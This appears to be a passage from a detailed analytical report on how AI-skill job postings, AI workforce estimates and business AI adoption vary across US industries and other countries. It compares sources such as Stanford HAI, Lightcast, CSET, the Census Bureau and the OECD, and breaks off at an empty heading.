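In the published national shares, AI hiring appears to spread across industries until 2022, become much more concentrated by 2024, and stop concentrating in 2025. The turning points in 2022 and 2025 are both doubtful.

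The published national shares for 2022 and 2023 are each too high to match the state data in the same edition. For 2023, the published national share is 1.62%, but California's share is 1.60%, and only eight states, counting Washington, D.C., exceed the national figure. Adding up the states gives about 461,000 AI postings out of 39 million, or 1.2%. With the state-based figures, the ratio dips only slightly in 2022 and then rises every year.

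The ratio of the information sector's share to the national share probably looks unchanged from 2024 to 2025 only because the data were revised. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition lowered the sector's 2024 share to 7.82% but gives no revised national share in its text. If the national share grew by 48% in 2025, as PwC's figures imply, it was about 1.7% in 2024 on the new basis, and the ratio rose from roughly 4.5 to 5.2.

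A comparison that needs no national figure gives the same result. Information's AI share can be divided by the median of the 15 sector shares, with both years again from one edition:

| Years | Ratio in first year | Ratio in second year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2022–23 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2023–24 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 2024–25 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

AI hiring thus became a little more even across sectors in 2022 and considerably less even in 2024 and 2025. Information's AI share also rose relative to that of professional services, the second-place sector, from 1.3 times as high in 2021 to twice as high in 2025. In the University of Maryland's data for late 2024, which use a narrower definition of AI jobs, information's share was 4.5 times the national share. This supports the finding of a large gap, but data from a single quarter can't show whether the gap was growing.

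There is also good evidence that employers in almost every industry became more likely to ask for AI skills. In every sector in the AI Index chart, a higher share of postings asked for them in 2025 than in 2024. PwC found an increase in all eight of its industry groups, including health, which the AI Index chart leaves out.

The information sector accounted for about a fifth of the national increase in AI's share of postings, if it placed 3.1% of all US postings, as PwC's technology, media and telecoms group did. Its gain of 5.4 points would then have added about 0.17 points to the national share, which rose by roughly 0.8 points. Professional services, with 7.2% of postings, would have added nearly as much from a gain of only 2.1 points.

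Stanford HAI names transportation, real estate and education as evidence that AI hiring is reaching beyond technology-driven industries. Real estate is a good example, but the other two are weaker. The share of job postings asking for AI skills grew by 55% in transportation, only a little faster than the national share, and by 19% in education, far more slowly. Education's share was above the national figure in 2024 but just below it in 2025.

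Indeed found that the share of marketing postings mentioning AI rose from 8.4% to 14.9% during 2025, while the share in human resources doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. Banks, wholesalers and property companies all employ marketing and human resources staff, so more AI postings in those occupations can raise the AI share in many industries at once. CBS News, citing Lightcast data, reports that over half of the 2024 postings asking for AI skills were outside information technology and computer science occupations. Many of those jobs could still be at technology companies, so the figure doesn't measure spread across industries.

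Some of the spread may also be superficial. About a quarter of postings that mention AI do so performatively, according to Indeed research cited in Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026). Such postings might describe the employer as "an AI-first company" or ask for "familiarity with AI". Lightcast counts only postings that list an AI skill, which should exclude some company slogans but not vague requests for AI knowledge. If these requests are more common outside technology, they exaggerate the spread, but Axios gives no breakdown by industry to test this.

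AI hiring has spread since 2021, with employers in nearly every industry asking for AI skills more often. It has also become more concentrated, because employers in the information sector increased their demand faster than most others. Among the other sectors, the pattern looks more like catching up, since demand has grown faster in real estate, utilities and wholesale trade than in finance, professional services and manufacturing.

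### Generative AI and agent skills

Generative AI was a tiny part of AI hiring in 2023. Kariuki reports that US postings naming it as a skill rose from 15,741 that year to 66,635 in 2024. In the 2026 edition, the count more than doubled from 65,557 in 2024 to 138,188 in 2025. Postings that mentioned large language models, the technology behind systems such as ChatGPT, also doubled in 2025, from 19,045 to 38,526.

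Generative AI's share of all AI postings grew in 2025 from around a tenth to about 14% (138,188 of roughly 995,000). Stanford HAI writes that this share fell by 5%, but that can't be right. The underlying chart shows a fall from 66.08% to 62.62%, and those percentages appear to compare generative AI with other terms in its own skill cluster.

Skills related to AI agents grew faster from a smaller base. *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, a Lightcast article by Hatton and Lowney, reports that employers placed over 86,000 postings with such skills in 2025 and that mentions rose by more than 280% in a year. In the AI Index data, postings with the term "agentic AI" rose from 151 to 16,541. Hatton and Lowney also write that postings mentioning ChatGPT decreased, but the AI Index count rose from 5,535 to 14,376. ChatGPT's share of agent-related mentions fell because newer terms grew faster.

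PwC's count of AI postings rose by 472,000 in 2025. Postings that name generative AI grew by about 73,000, and agent postings grew by roughly 63,000 if they rose at the same rate as mentions. Even if no posting contained both, together they would account for less than a third of the increase. Their true contribution was probably smaller, because many of these postings would have counted as AI jobs anyway for listing machine learning or another established skill.

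Most of the growth came in the more general "artificial intelligence" cluster, which rose from 0.94% of postings for 2024 in Kariuki's figures to 1.70% for 2025 in the following edition. Machine learning rose only from 0.92% to 0.99%. The editions are not fully comparable, but the contrast is large, and it fits PwC's finding that user roles grew by 427,000 in 2025 and developer roles by only 44,000.

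Generative AI may still have driven more of the growth than the skill counts indicate, because a company that wants staff to use ChatGPT may write only "artificial intelligence" in its advertisement. Indeed dates the recovery in AI postings to mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and attributes it to demand for generative AI skills. The timing fits that explanation, but the technology slump was also bottoming out then.

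Neither Stanford HAI nor Lightcast breaks down generative AI or agent postings by industry, but the companies with the most agent postings give some indication for agents. The top ten include Amazon, Microsoft, and consultancies such as KPMG and Accenture. Amazon's postings would normally count as retail, Microsoft's as information, and the consultancies' as professional services.

Fortune 1000 companies placed about 30% of agent postings but only 12% of all postings. Six of the ten leading occupations were technical, which suggests employers mainly wanted people to build agents. Hatton and Lowney note that the consultancies are building agents to sell as well as to use.

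### Early figures for 2026

AI's share of job postings on Indeed was 4.2% at the end of December 2025. It rose to 4.9% at the end of February, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026), and to 5.4% at the end of April, according to the May edition.

This time, the fall in total postings explains little of the increase in the AI share. Total postings on Indeed fell by about 3%, from 6% above their pre-pandemic level in December to 2.4% above it in April. The AI share rose by 29%, so the number of AI postings must have grown by roughly a quarter in those four months. At the end of 2025, the number of AI postings was still below its early-2022 peak, even though the AI share was at a record high.

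Figures for the first quarter of 2026 also suggest a higher AI share. Dedicated AI occupations made up 0.3% of postings and 7% of what Hatton and Lowney call "AI adoption", a term their article doesn't define. If it means all postings with AI skills, the AI share was about 4.3% (0.3 ÷ 0.07), well above the 2.56% for 2025. Even on that definition, the share could be anywhere from 3.3% to 5.4%, because both figures are rounded.

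None of these 2026 figures is broken down by industry. The 2026 publications from PwC and the University of Maryland cover postings only up to 2025. The Maryland researchers report that sectors with the fastest growth in AI hiring often had stronger demand for workers overall. In those sectors, the AI share probably didn't rise only because employers advertised fewer other jobs.

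## From job postings to people employed

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that jobs building AI systems made up about 0.8% of US postings in 2025 but only about 0.3% of employment in March 2026. The figures measure different things. A posting is a request for a worker, a hire is a person starting a job, and employment is the number of people in jobs on a given date.

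### Why a sector can post more and employ fewer

The number of AI workers in a sector rises when employers hire people or train existing staff, and falls when people leave. Suppose employers in two sectors place one AI posting for every hire and train nobody (the numbers are invented):

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers at the start of the year | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| AI workers who leave | 1,000 | 2,000 |
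| AI workers hired | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| AI workers at the end of the year | 10,500 | 4,000 |
| AI postings | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Sector B has a third more AI postings than sector A but less than half as many AI workers, and its number of AI workers does not grow over the year. Its employers keep advertising because half their AI staff leave.

The link between postings and employment depends on three other numbers. If f is the number of hires per posting, d the proportion of workers who leave in a year, and g the growth rate of the workforce, then without any retraining:

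AI workers = AI postings × f ÷ (d + g)

For sector A this gives 1,500 × 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) = 10,000, and for sector B it gives 2,000 × 1 ÷ 0.50 = 4,000. The AI Index postings series doesn't include any of the three numbers, and all of them can differ between sectors.

### Estimates of the AI workforce

Rathinam and Kinoshita of CSET counted only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, excluding those in which people use AI tools for other work. They found 331,445 such postings in Lightcast's data for 2025, about a third of the number that the AI Index counts by skill.

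To find these postings, experts first labelled 1,023 advertisements by hand. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules, some based on keywords and some on prompts to language models. They used the rules to label 50,000 postings, then trained a classifier on those postings. They tested the classifier on 108 more hand-labelled postings. The published accuracy figures imply that it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63.

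The test is limited evidence of the classifier's accuracy across all postings, because AI development jobs made up 42% of the test postings but under 1% of all postings. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the roughly 41 million postings in 2025, it would add about 41,000 false positives, an eighth of the AI development total. The error rate on ordinary postings is unknown.

The researchers estimated that about 519,000 people do this work by multiplying each occupation's total employment by the proportion of its postings that were for AI development. For example, 52% of data scientist postings from 2010 to early 2026 were for AI development, so 100,000 data scientists would count as 52,000 AI developers. This method assumes that AI development makes up the same proportion of jobs as of postings, and Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this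 for AI jobs. The estimate would be too high if employers ask for AI skills in new positions more often than their existing staff use them.

For the same reason, the estimate can't serve as an independent check on postings. There were 0.64 AI development postings for every AI developer, compared with about 0.25 postings per worker in the economy as a whole. The higher ratio could reflect high turnover or fast growth, but the researchers don't state which years' postings they used to calculate the proportions. If they used all postings since 2010, a period over which AI development averaged 0.3% of postings, their workforce estimate would be too low for 2026, which would explain some of the gap between the two ratios.

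Managers, such as vice presidents of engineering, make up a larger share of the estimated workforce than of the postings. This difference does fit the stock-and-flow example. Companies often promote people into such jobs, so they may advertise few of them.

ITIF's *US Ranks 10th Among OECD Countries* (2023), a commentary from a technology-policy think tank, cites an OECD working paper by Andrew Green and Lucas Lamby that put the AI workforce at 0.37% of US workers in 2019. Green and Lamby counted people with skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning who could develop and maintain AI systems. Their figure for 2019 is higher than CSET's for 2026, although demand for AI skills grew considerably in between. The two estimates define AI workers differently, so they can't show a trend.

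### Technical workers by industry

CSET has published an industry breakdown only for a much broader group: everyone in 54 occupations whose members work on AI or could do so with minor training. In *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) used the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found 14 million such workers in 2018, or 8.9% of US employment. Using the same definition, Rathinam and Kinoshita put the number at nearly 28 million today, 54 times their estimate of AI developers.

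The table shows where the two technical groups from CSET's postings study worked. Technical Team 1 includes software developers and data scientists, and Technical Team 2 includes many engineers and scientists. A dash means the sector was not among the group's largest employers.

| Industry | Technical Team 1, 2018 | Technical Team 2, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 37.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 12.2% | – |
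| Public administration | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Metal, machinery and equipment manufacturing | 7.1% | 27.6% |
| Information | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Educational services | – | 7.4% |

Professional services employed about 1.8 million members of Technical Team 1, compared with roughly 314,000 in information. Computer systems design firms, which build and run systems for clients, were the largest employers within professional services. The information sector had the highest AI share of job postings but employed a small part of the country's core technical workforce.

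These figures cover whole occupations, so most of the people counted may never have worked on AI. Core technical staff in the information sector would have to be 5.7 times as likely to work on AI as those in professional services for the two sectors to have equal numbers of AI workers. In 2025, the AI share of postings was only twice as high in information. If its technical staff are also about twice as likely to work on AI, professional services employs nearly three times as many AI workers.

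That comparison is rough because it combines staff numbers from 2018 with postings from 2025. The AI share also covers all postings, not just technical ones, and the two sources classify employers differently. But the gap is wide enough that the information sector's lead in AI share is poor evidence that it employs the most AI workers.

CSET's *The U.S. AI Workforce*, a later report with a similar title, found that the broad workforce grew between 2018 and 2022. Commercial occupations, whose workers help to market, buy or expand AI products, grew by a particularly high percentage. Like CSET's count of postings by occupation, these figures don't show whether more of those workers work on AI.

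### LinkedIn's record of hires

LinkedIn's data show hires more directly than job postings do, because members add new employers to their profiles. To measure AI hiring, LinkedIn compares growth in the hiring rate of members who have AI skills or AI occupations with growth in hiring overall. In the United States, AI hiring grew about 9% relative to overall hiring in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

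The AI share of US postings grew by about 48% that year, by PwC's counts. The two figures can differ this much because LinkedIn counts AI specialists who change jobs, whatever the new job involves, while Lightcast counts postings that list AI skills, whoever is hired. An accountant who starts a job that requires ChatGPT may never list an AI skill on LinkedIn. Since PwC found that most of the growth in postings came from jobs using AI, hiring of AI specialists would be expected to rise much less.

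LinkedIn also measures AI talent concentration, the share of members it classifies as AI talent. The United States was not among the top 15 countries in 2025, and the lowest of those had 0.95%. Less than 1% of US members therefore count as AI talent, although 2.56% of US postings listed AI skills.

Both measures depend on what LinkedIn members write about themselves. Some list AI skills they barely use, and others don't update their profiles until they look for a new job. LinkedIn probably also covers software engineers and consultants better than farm or warehouse workers, which would distort any comparison between industries. The charts in the 2026 AI Index break down AI hiring and AI talent by country, so they can't be used to check the ranking of US sectors.

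### What employers mean when they mention AI

Some postings that mention AI are not for AI jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab examined several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 that contained at least one of 591 AI-related keywords. Researchers extracted the words around each mention, used topic-modelling software to find 27 themes, and merged these into five categories. They assigned each posting to the category that fitted best, or to none.

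| What the mention was about | Share of postings that mention AI |
|---|---|
| Developing AI or using it directly | 52.1% |
| No clear theme | about 25% |
| AI tools for recruiting staff | 13.6% |
| Systems design, and AI-powered services such as chatbots | about 8% |
| Matching truck drivers with loads | 1% |

Even the largest category includes both engineers who develop models and people who write prompts or add AI features to products, so it isn't a count of AI developers.

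The recruiting category is the most misleading for anyone counting AI jobs. Restaurants, for example, directed applicants to an AI hiring platform or text-message service. In food preparation and service, 95% of AI mentions were about recruitment, so at most 5% described something the worker would do. For nurses and medical technicians, the recruitment share was around 70%. That may be too high, because the researchers merged themes in a way that also put some mentions of patient care and healthcare innovation into the recruiting category.

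Postings for truck drivers can also mention AI without requiring AI skills. Of the driving postings that mentioned AI, 47% referred to software that matches drivers with loads. In marketing, management, and arts and entertainment, by contrast, more than 60% of AI mentions were about developing or using the technology.

Indeed Hiring Lab groups jobs by occupation, so these percentages can't correct an industry's AI share, but they indicate the likely direction of the error. Software and data jobs had the highest proportion of mentions about developing or using AI, while food service and health care had some of the lowest. If Lightcast's software mistakes some of the other mentions for required skills, removing them would probably widen the information sector's lead.

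Casual mentions of AI may be getting harder to tell from real requirements as employers use broader language. Nearly 74% of the postings in Indeed's sample used the term "AI", while only 2% named ChatGPT. In the AI Index, most of the growth in 2025 came from the general "artificial intelligence" skill cluster, where this distinction is hardest to make.

### AI work bought from other industries

The industry that employs an AI worker may not be the one that uses the work. Suppose consultancies employ 100 AI workers, banks 40 and hospitals 5, and the consultancies sell most of their work to banks and hospitals (again with invented numbers):

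| Employer | AI workers employed | Working for consultancies | Working for banks | Working for hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancies | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Banks | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Hospitals | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 145 | 20 | 90 | 35 |

Consultancies employ the most AI workers, but banks use the most AI labour. Hospitals use seven times as much AI labour as their own staff provide. Job postings would record only the industry that employs the workers, not the one that uses their work. Staffing agencies create the same mismatch because they hire people to work for other businesses.

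Software widens the gap further because a company can sell the same product to thousands of customers. A clinic can use an AI transcription service every day without employing anyone to build it. The engineers who build the service count once, in the software company's industry, however many clinics subscribe.

Many businesses buy AI, but one widely available figure overstates how many. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That matches the payments company Ramp's index, which was 55.9% that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp's index covers businesses in its own transaction sample, not all US businesses. Companies that choose a newer financial-technology provider may well be quicker to buy AI.

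Health care offers better evidence that AI use can spread without AI recruitment. AI jobs made up at most 0.05% of the sector's postings in the University of Maryland's data for late 2024. Yet *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the Census Bureau survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026. The national figure was 25.0%. Doctors' offices and other outpatient services used AI at about twice the rate of nursing and residential care facilities.

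The two years between those figures can't explain such a large difference in rank. Most of these businesses must be buying AI tools or letting existing staff use them, and few need to hire an AI specialist to do either.

### Business use of AI by industry

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives the best official comparison of AI use across US industries. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six panels, and each business reports every 12 weeks whether it used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses, or roughly 10%, responded to the more detailed AI questions from late 2025 to early 2026. The survey excludes farms, so it can't show whether agriculture's brief third place in the postings ranking reflected wider use of AI.

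*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, in the latest figures, 25.0% of US establishments use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months. Current use is above 60% in computing and publishing, which are narrower industries than the NAICS sectors and fall largely within information. For the whole information sector, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 39.7% as of May 3.

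The table compares this measure with AI postings. Each multiple is a sector's figure divided by the national figure from the same source and period, because overall AI use rose during 2026. The postings multiple for health care comes from the Maryland data, and the other postings multiples come from the AI Index for 2025.

| Sector | Businesses using AI | National figure at the time | Multiple for AI use | Multiple for AI postings |
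|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 19.8% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional services | about 33% | 18% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 19.8% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | 25.0% | 1.0 | below 0.1 |
| Retail trade | about 14% | 19.8% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The figure for professional services comes from FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates*, which summarises a note by the Federal Reserve (2026). The summary also puts finance at roughly 30%, compared with 33.9% in the table.

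Information, professional services and finance lead both rankings, but the order of second and third place is uncertain. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, gives standard errors of about one to three percentage points for the sector estimates. If each sector's standard error is two points, the 5.8-point gap between information and finance is about twice the standard error of the difference. The gap between finance and professional services is too small to rank them.

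Manufacturing had the fourth-highest AI share of job postings in 2025 but ranks in the lower half of sectors by business use of AI, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Education ranks near the top by use, alongside the three sectors that lead in postings, even though its own AI share of postings is just below the national figure. Teachers and administrators can use AI for writing and research without anyone advertising an AI job.

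Company size probably explains much of manufacturing's drop. Makers of computers and electronic products placed nearly half of the sector's AI postings. A large manufacturer can place thousands, but the survey's headline figures count it as one business, the same as a small machine shop. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms across the economy used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI.

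AI use also looks more even across sectors partly because each business is counted only as using AI or not. A publisher that drafts marketing copy with a chatbot counts as much as one where half the staff build models. Nationally, 19.8% of businesses use AI, so even a sector where every business used it would have only about 5.1 times the national rate. The AI share of postings in a sector can be a much larger multiple of the national share.

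The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag reports a national rate of 10% that September and 17.3% in November, under the broader question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes another change in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", though the new question still mentions the old name. This change seems to have had little effect overall, since the national rate moved from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. Health care's rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first survey with the new wording, but a drop of that size could also be sampling error.

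### Whether a sector is absorbing AI workers

A sector absorbs AI workers if it employs more of them at the end of a period than at the start. This can't be determined from postings without figures for hires and departures. CSET's national estimates are consistent with a wide range of workforce growth. If each of the 331,445 AI development postings led to one hire and a fifth of the 519,000 workers left their jobs, the workforce would grow by about 228,000 in a year, or 44%. If only half the postings led to a hire and 30% of the workers left, it would grow by about 10,000, or 2%.

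The evidence of strong demand for AI skills is strongest for the information sector. It leads in both AI postings and business use of AI, and postings for technical jobs like those it advertises are the least likely to mention AI only in passing. But its rising AI share doesn't show how many AI workers it gained. Employers might be replacing people who left, or asking for AI skills in jobs that previously didn't require them. A company that hires an AI engineer to replace a web developer gains an AI worker without increasing its total staff.

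Total employment could fall even as the number of AI workers rises. According to Lichtenberg, economists at Goldman Sachs found that industries with higher AI adoption tended to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. They call the relationship statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the weakness.

Wider use of AI doesn't necessarily create AI jobs either. The NC Department of Commerce found that about 97% of AI-using businesses in North Carolina reported no change in employment. The few that changed their operations to support AI most often developed new workflows or trained current staff. Training adds AI workers without job postings, so a sector where it is common could do a lot of AI work and still rank near the bottom in postings.

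Professional services probably employs more AI workers than the information sector, because its technical workforce is far larger. But many of these workers serve clients in other industries, so even an accurate count would overstate how much AI labour professional services itself uses. In health care, a count would understate it, because hospitals and clinics use AI built by other companies' employees.

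## The industry pattern outside the United States

In other countries too, most AI postings come from a few sectors, mainly information, professional services, finance and manufacturing. Information ranks first by AI share in the US, but its rank elsewhere is much harder to tell because countries separate information from professional services differently. Stanford HAI publishes sector figures only for the United States. For other places it gives national AI shares, such as 4.7% in Singapore, 3.5% in Hong Kong and 1.9% in the United Kingdom for 2025, compared with 2.6% in the US. Industry detail for other countries comes from separate studies, several by the OECD.

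### Six countries during the pandemic

The US was the only one of six countries in the Burning Glass data where the AI share of job postings fell in 2020. The US share recovered in 2021, while the shares in the UK and Singapore fell.

| Country | Change, 2019–20 | AI share, 2020 | AI share, 2021 | Change, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Down | 0.8% | 0.90% | Up |
| United Kingdom | Not down | 0.8% | 0.74% | Down |
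| Canada | Not down | 0.7% | 0.78% | Up |
| Australia | Not down | 0.5% | 0.58% | Up |
| New Zealand | Not down | 0.2% | 0.25% | Up |
| Singapore | Not down | 2.4% | 2.33% | Down |

The 2020 figures come from Stanford HAI's 2021 edition, and the 2021 figures come from its next edition. The two declines in 2021 were small. If the editions are comparable, the rounded figures are consistent with a fall of 0.01 to 0.11 percentage points in the UK and 0.02 to 0.12 in Singapore.

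The pandemic disrupted all six economies, so if it generally lowered the AI share, the other five countries should have shown a fall in 2020 as well. The pandemic alone therefore can't explain the US decline. But the contrast doesn't prove that employers elsewhere kept recruiting AI workers, because a collapse in ordinary hiring can hide a fall in AI postings. These invented numbers show how:

| Year | All postings | AI postings | AI share |
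|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | 0.70% |
| 2020 | 750,000 | 6,300 | 0.84% |
| 2021 | 1,000,000 | 7,400 | 0.74% |

Employers in this country cut AI postings by a tenth in 2020 and more than restored them in 2021, yet the AI share of all postings rose in 2020 and fell in 2021. The same could have happened in the UK and Singapore. It didn't happen in the US data, where total recorded postings fell proportionally less than AI postings, if they fell at all.

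If most of the job sites that Burning Glass added in 2020 were American, this change in data collection would partly explain why the US looks different from the other five countries. The contrast with those countries makes this explanation more plausible than the US figures alone did.

Job postings from Australia and New Zealand are weak evidence either way. Two OECD researchers, Squicciarini and Nachtigall, left both countries out of their cross-country comparison of Burning Glass data up to 2018 because of concerns about how representative the postings were.

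### The OECD's study of four countries

In *Demand for AI skills in jobs* (2021), Squicciarini and Nachtigall examined job postings from 2012 to 2018 in Canada, Singapore, the UK and the US. They counted a posting as AI-related if it listed at least two AI skills from different groups of concepts, only one of which could be software. "Neural networks" and "convolutional neural networks" counted as one skill, so a posting that listed both still needed another.

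This rule is much stricter than the AI Index's. Accepting a single keyword from the researchers' list would have multiplied the 2018 count by about five in Canada, the UK and the US, and by about three in Singapore. Most of the extra postings would have been counted because they mentioned Python, a programming language with many uses besides AI.

Information and communication, finance, and professional services had the largest shares of AI postings in all four countries. Manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, and education also had considerable shares. Public administration and defence had a relatively high share in Singapore but did not rank high elsewhere. In the UK, mining and quarrying seemed to account for more than 5% of AI postings in 2012 and 2013. There were far fewer AI postings then, so a handful of employers could have caused this, and the same may be true of agriculture's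 jump in the US.

Squicciarini and Nachtigall call the top three sectors the most "AI job-intensive", but their charts show each sector's share of a country's AI postings, not the share of the sector's own postings that are for AI jobs. The main charts combine the three leading sectors into one group, which the researchers could separate only for the UK and Singapore. The study therefore supports the leading group in the US ranking but can't confirm that the information sector comes first within it.

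Many postings also had no known sector. The researchers filled some gaps by looking at other postings from the same employer, but for 2018 they still lacked a sector for 19% of postings in the US, 26% in Canada, 45% in the UK and 63% in Singapore.

Singapore's ranking depends heavily on the assumption that postings with no listed sector resemble the rest. Suppose finance places 20% of the AI postings whose sector is known, and AI postings lack a sector as often as other postings do. Finance's true share could then be anywhere from 16% (if none of the postings without a sector were in finance) to 35% (if all of them were) in the US, and from 7% to 70% in Singapore, though the extremes are unlikely.

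### Fourteen countries from 2019 to 2022

*Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues, 2023) is a later OECD study that spans the pandemic. It covers the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and ten European countries: the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden. It uses Lightcast data and a list of 211 keywords. A posting counted as an AI posting if it asked for one skill specific to AI or two generic ones.

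The average AI share across the 14 countries rose from 0.30% in 2019 to 0.40% in 2022, according to the OECD's *The human behind the machine* (2023), a chapter based on the study. The chapter also shows which sectors placed the AI postings, averaged over the four years:

| Sector | Average share of all AI postings | Countries with the highest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 25% | New Zealand (50%), France (36%), US (30%) |
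| Information and communications technology | 24% | Spain (45%), Belgium (40%), Italy (40%) |
| Manufacturing | 13% | Germany (23%), Sweden (21%), Switzerland (21%) |

Manufacturing ranks third, the place finance held in the earlier study. Both results can be right, because the studies cover different countries and use different definitions.

The OECD thinks the differences between countries probably reflect what their economies specialise in, and the skills that employers request support this. Skills in the autonomous driving cluster appeared in 19% of AI postings in France and 17% in Sweden, which both have large vehicle makers, but in under 4% in New Zealand. The cluster also includes remote sensing, so not all of these postings were about cars.

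Lightcast wrote in its summary of the study that manufacturing "leads" in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. The figures show that manufacturing's share of AI postings was higher in these countries than in the other 11, not that manufacturing had the most AI postings of any sector there.

The study also found that the share of each sector's postings that listed AI skills was considerably higher in professional services, information technology and manufacturing than elsewhere, and virtually zero in agriculture, transport, and accommodation and food. Agriculture's third place in the US in 2020 was therefore not part of a wider international pattern. This doesn't show that the US figure was wrong, because a one-year rise of one percentage point in a single country would add only about 0.02 points to a simple average of 14 countries over four years.

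From 2019 to 2022, the share of job postings seeking AI workers grew substantially in the three leading sectors and barely changed in sectors where it started very low.

Growth in the AI share varied more between countries. The share rose by 155% in Spain, 150% in New Zealand and 22% in the US, but did not change in Sweden or Austria, according to a VoxEU column by the researchers. New Zealand started at 0.07%, so its 150% increase amounts to about 0.1 percentage points, less than the US gain from 0.69% to 0.84%. Faster growth from a low base is consistent with a more mature US market, but the lack of change in Sweden and Austria is less so. The US share fell in 2020, but by 2022 it was above its 2019 level.

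### Where computer services belong

NAICS classifies custom software firms under professional services. The International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC), which the OECD uses to compare countries, and the UK's own system both put computer programming and consultancy under information and communication. A software consultancy with offices in Boston and London can therefore be counted under professional services in the US figures and under information and communication in the British ones.

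*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Donaldson, 2026), a study for the UK government, shows how much this matters. Donaldson ran three overlapping searches of UK postings from 2021 to 2023 in Lightcast's database. "Experts" are people in highly technical AI roles, "specialists" are technical staff who put AI to use, and "implementers" include both groups and others who work with AI. The table shows the four largest industries for implementers, excluding recruitment agencies.

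| Industry | Experts | Specialists | Implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programming and consultancy | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Education | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| Financial services | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Head offices and management consultancy | 8% | 6% | 7% |

Under the UK system, the information sector placed at least 25% of specialist postings, with 21 points from computer programming and 4 from telecommunications. Professional services placed at least 15%, from management consultancy, legal and accounting firms, and other professional activities. If computer programming moves to professional services, as it largely would under NAICS, that sector's share rises to at least 36%, putting it ahead of information, which keeps only telecommunications and some industries too small for Donaldson's list.

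This ranking is by number of postings. The effect on AI shares is less clear because it also depends on how many other jobs computer services firms advertise. Still, the order of information and professional services can be compared between countries only if they use the same classification.

Researchers can only roughly convert industry codes between national systems. Squicciarini and Nachtigall translated the American, British and Singaporean systems into ISIC. When a North American posting had only a broad sector code, they divided it among narrower industries in proportion to the number of more detailed postings in each. Lightcast also uses different classifications for English-speaking countries and continental Europe, so Borgonovi and colleagues had to harmonise those.

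### Evidence from the UK and India

Education ranks second in the UK, but in the US the AI share of education postings is slightly below the national figure. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because Donaldson's figures are each industry's share of AI postings. Donaldson also excludes recruitment agencies, which probably raises education's share because universities are more likely than companies to advertise their own jobs. Agencies placed 51% of expert postings and 38% of the others. Education had about 28,000 implementer postings, which is 13% of those with a known industry but only 6% of all 448,484.

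Other British studies match the US ranking more closely. FE News' *AI in the UK Report* (2022), a Lightcast study, lists information and communication, finance and insurance, and professional services as the sectors with the highest shares. It reports that the number of AI postings grew in every industry from 2015 to 2021. The OECD paper *Measuring the demand for AI skills in the United Kingdom*, which covers 2012 to 2022, finds that demand spread from information and communications to other industries, and that finance increasingly sought AI skills.

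Donaldson found that UK AI postings peaked in mid-2022 and fell the following year by 47% for experts, 29% for specialists and 38% for implementers. He suggests that layoffs and hiring freezes in technology, along with wider economic conditions, were likely causes. The US AI share also fell in 2023, so the 2023 downturn looks much more international than the one in 2020.

AI hiring in India took off at about the same time as in richer countries. Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Services-Led Growth*, used vacancies from the country's largest jobs website and found that demand for AI skills in services grew almost exponentially from 2016, driven by the largest firms and high-tech clusters.

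The Indian data cover what Copestake and colleagues describe as a "predominantly white-collar service sector" and largely leave out farms and factories, so they can't be used to test the full US ranking. The researchers also found that demand for AI skills reduced an establishment's other postings, which would further raise the AI share of its postings.

More recent Indian figures group jobs by occupation rather than industry. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found that AI appeared in 39% of data and analytics postings in September 2025, 23% of software development postings, 18% of insurance postings and 17% of industrial engineering postings. Finance and manufacturing firms employ many insurance workers and industrial engineers, so these figures are compatible with the US pattern.

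### Comparing levels across countries

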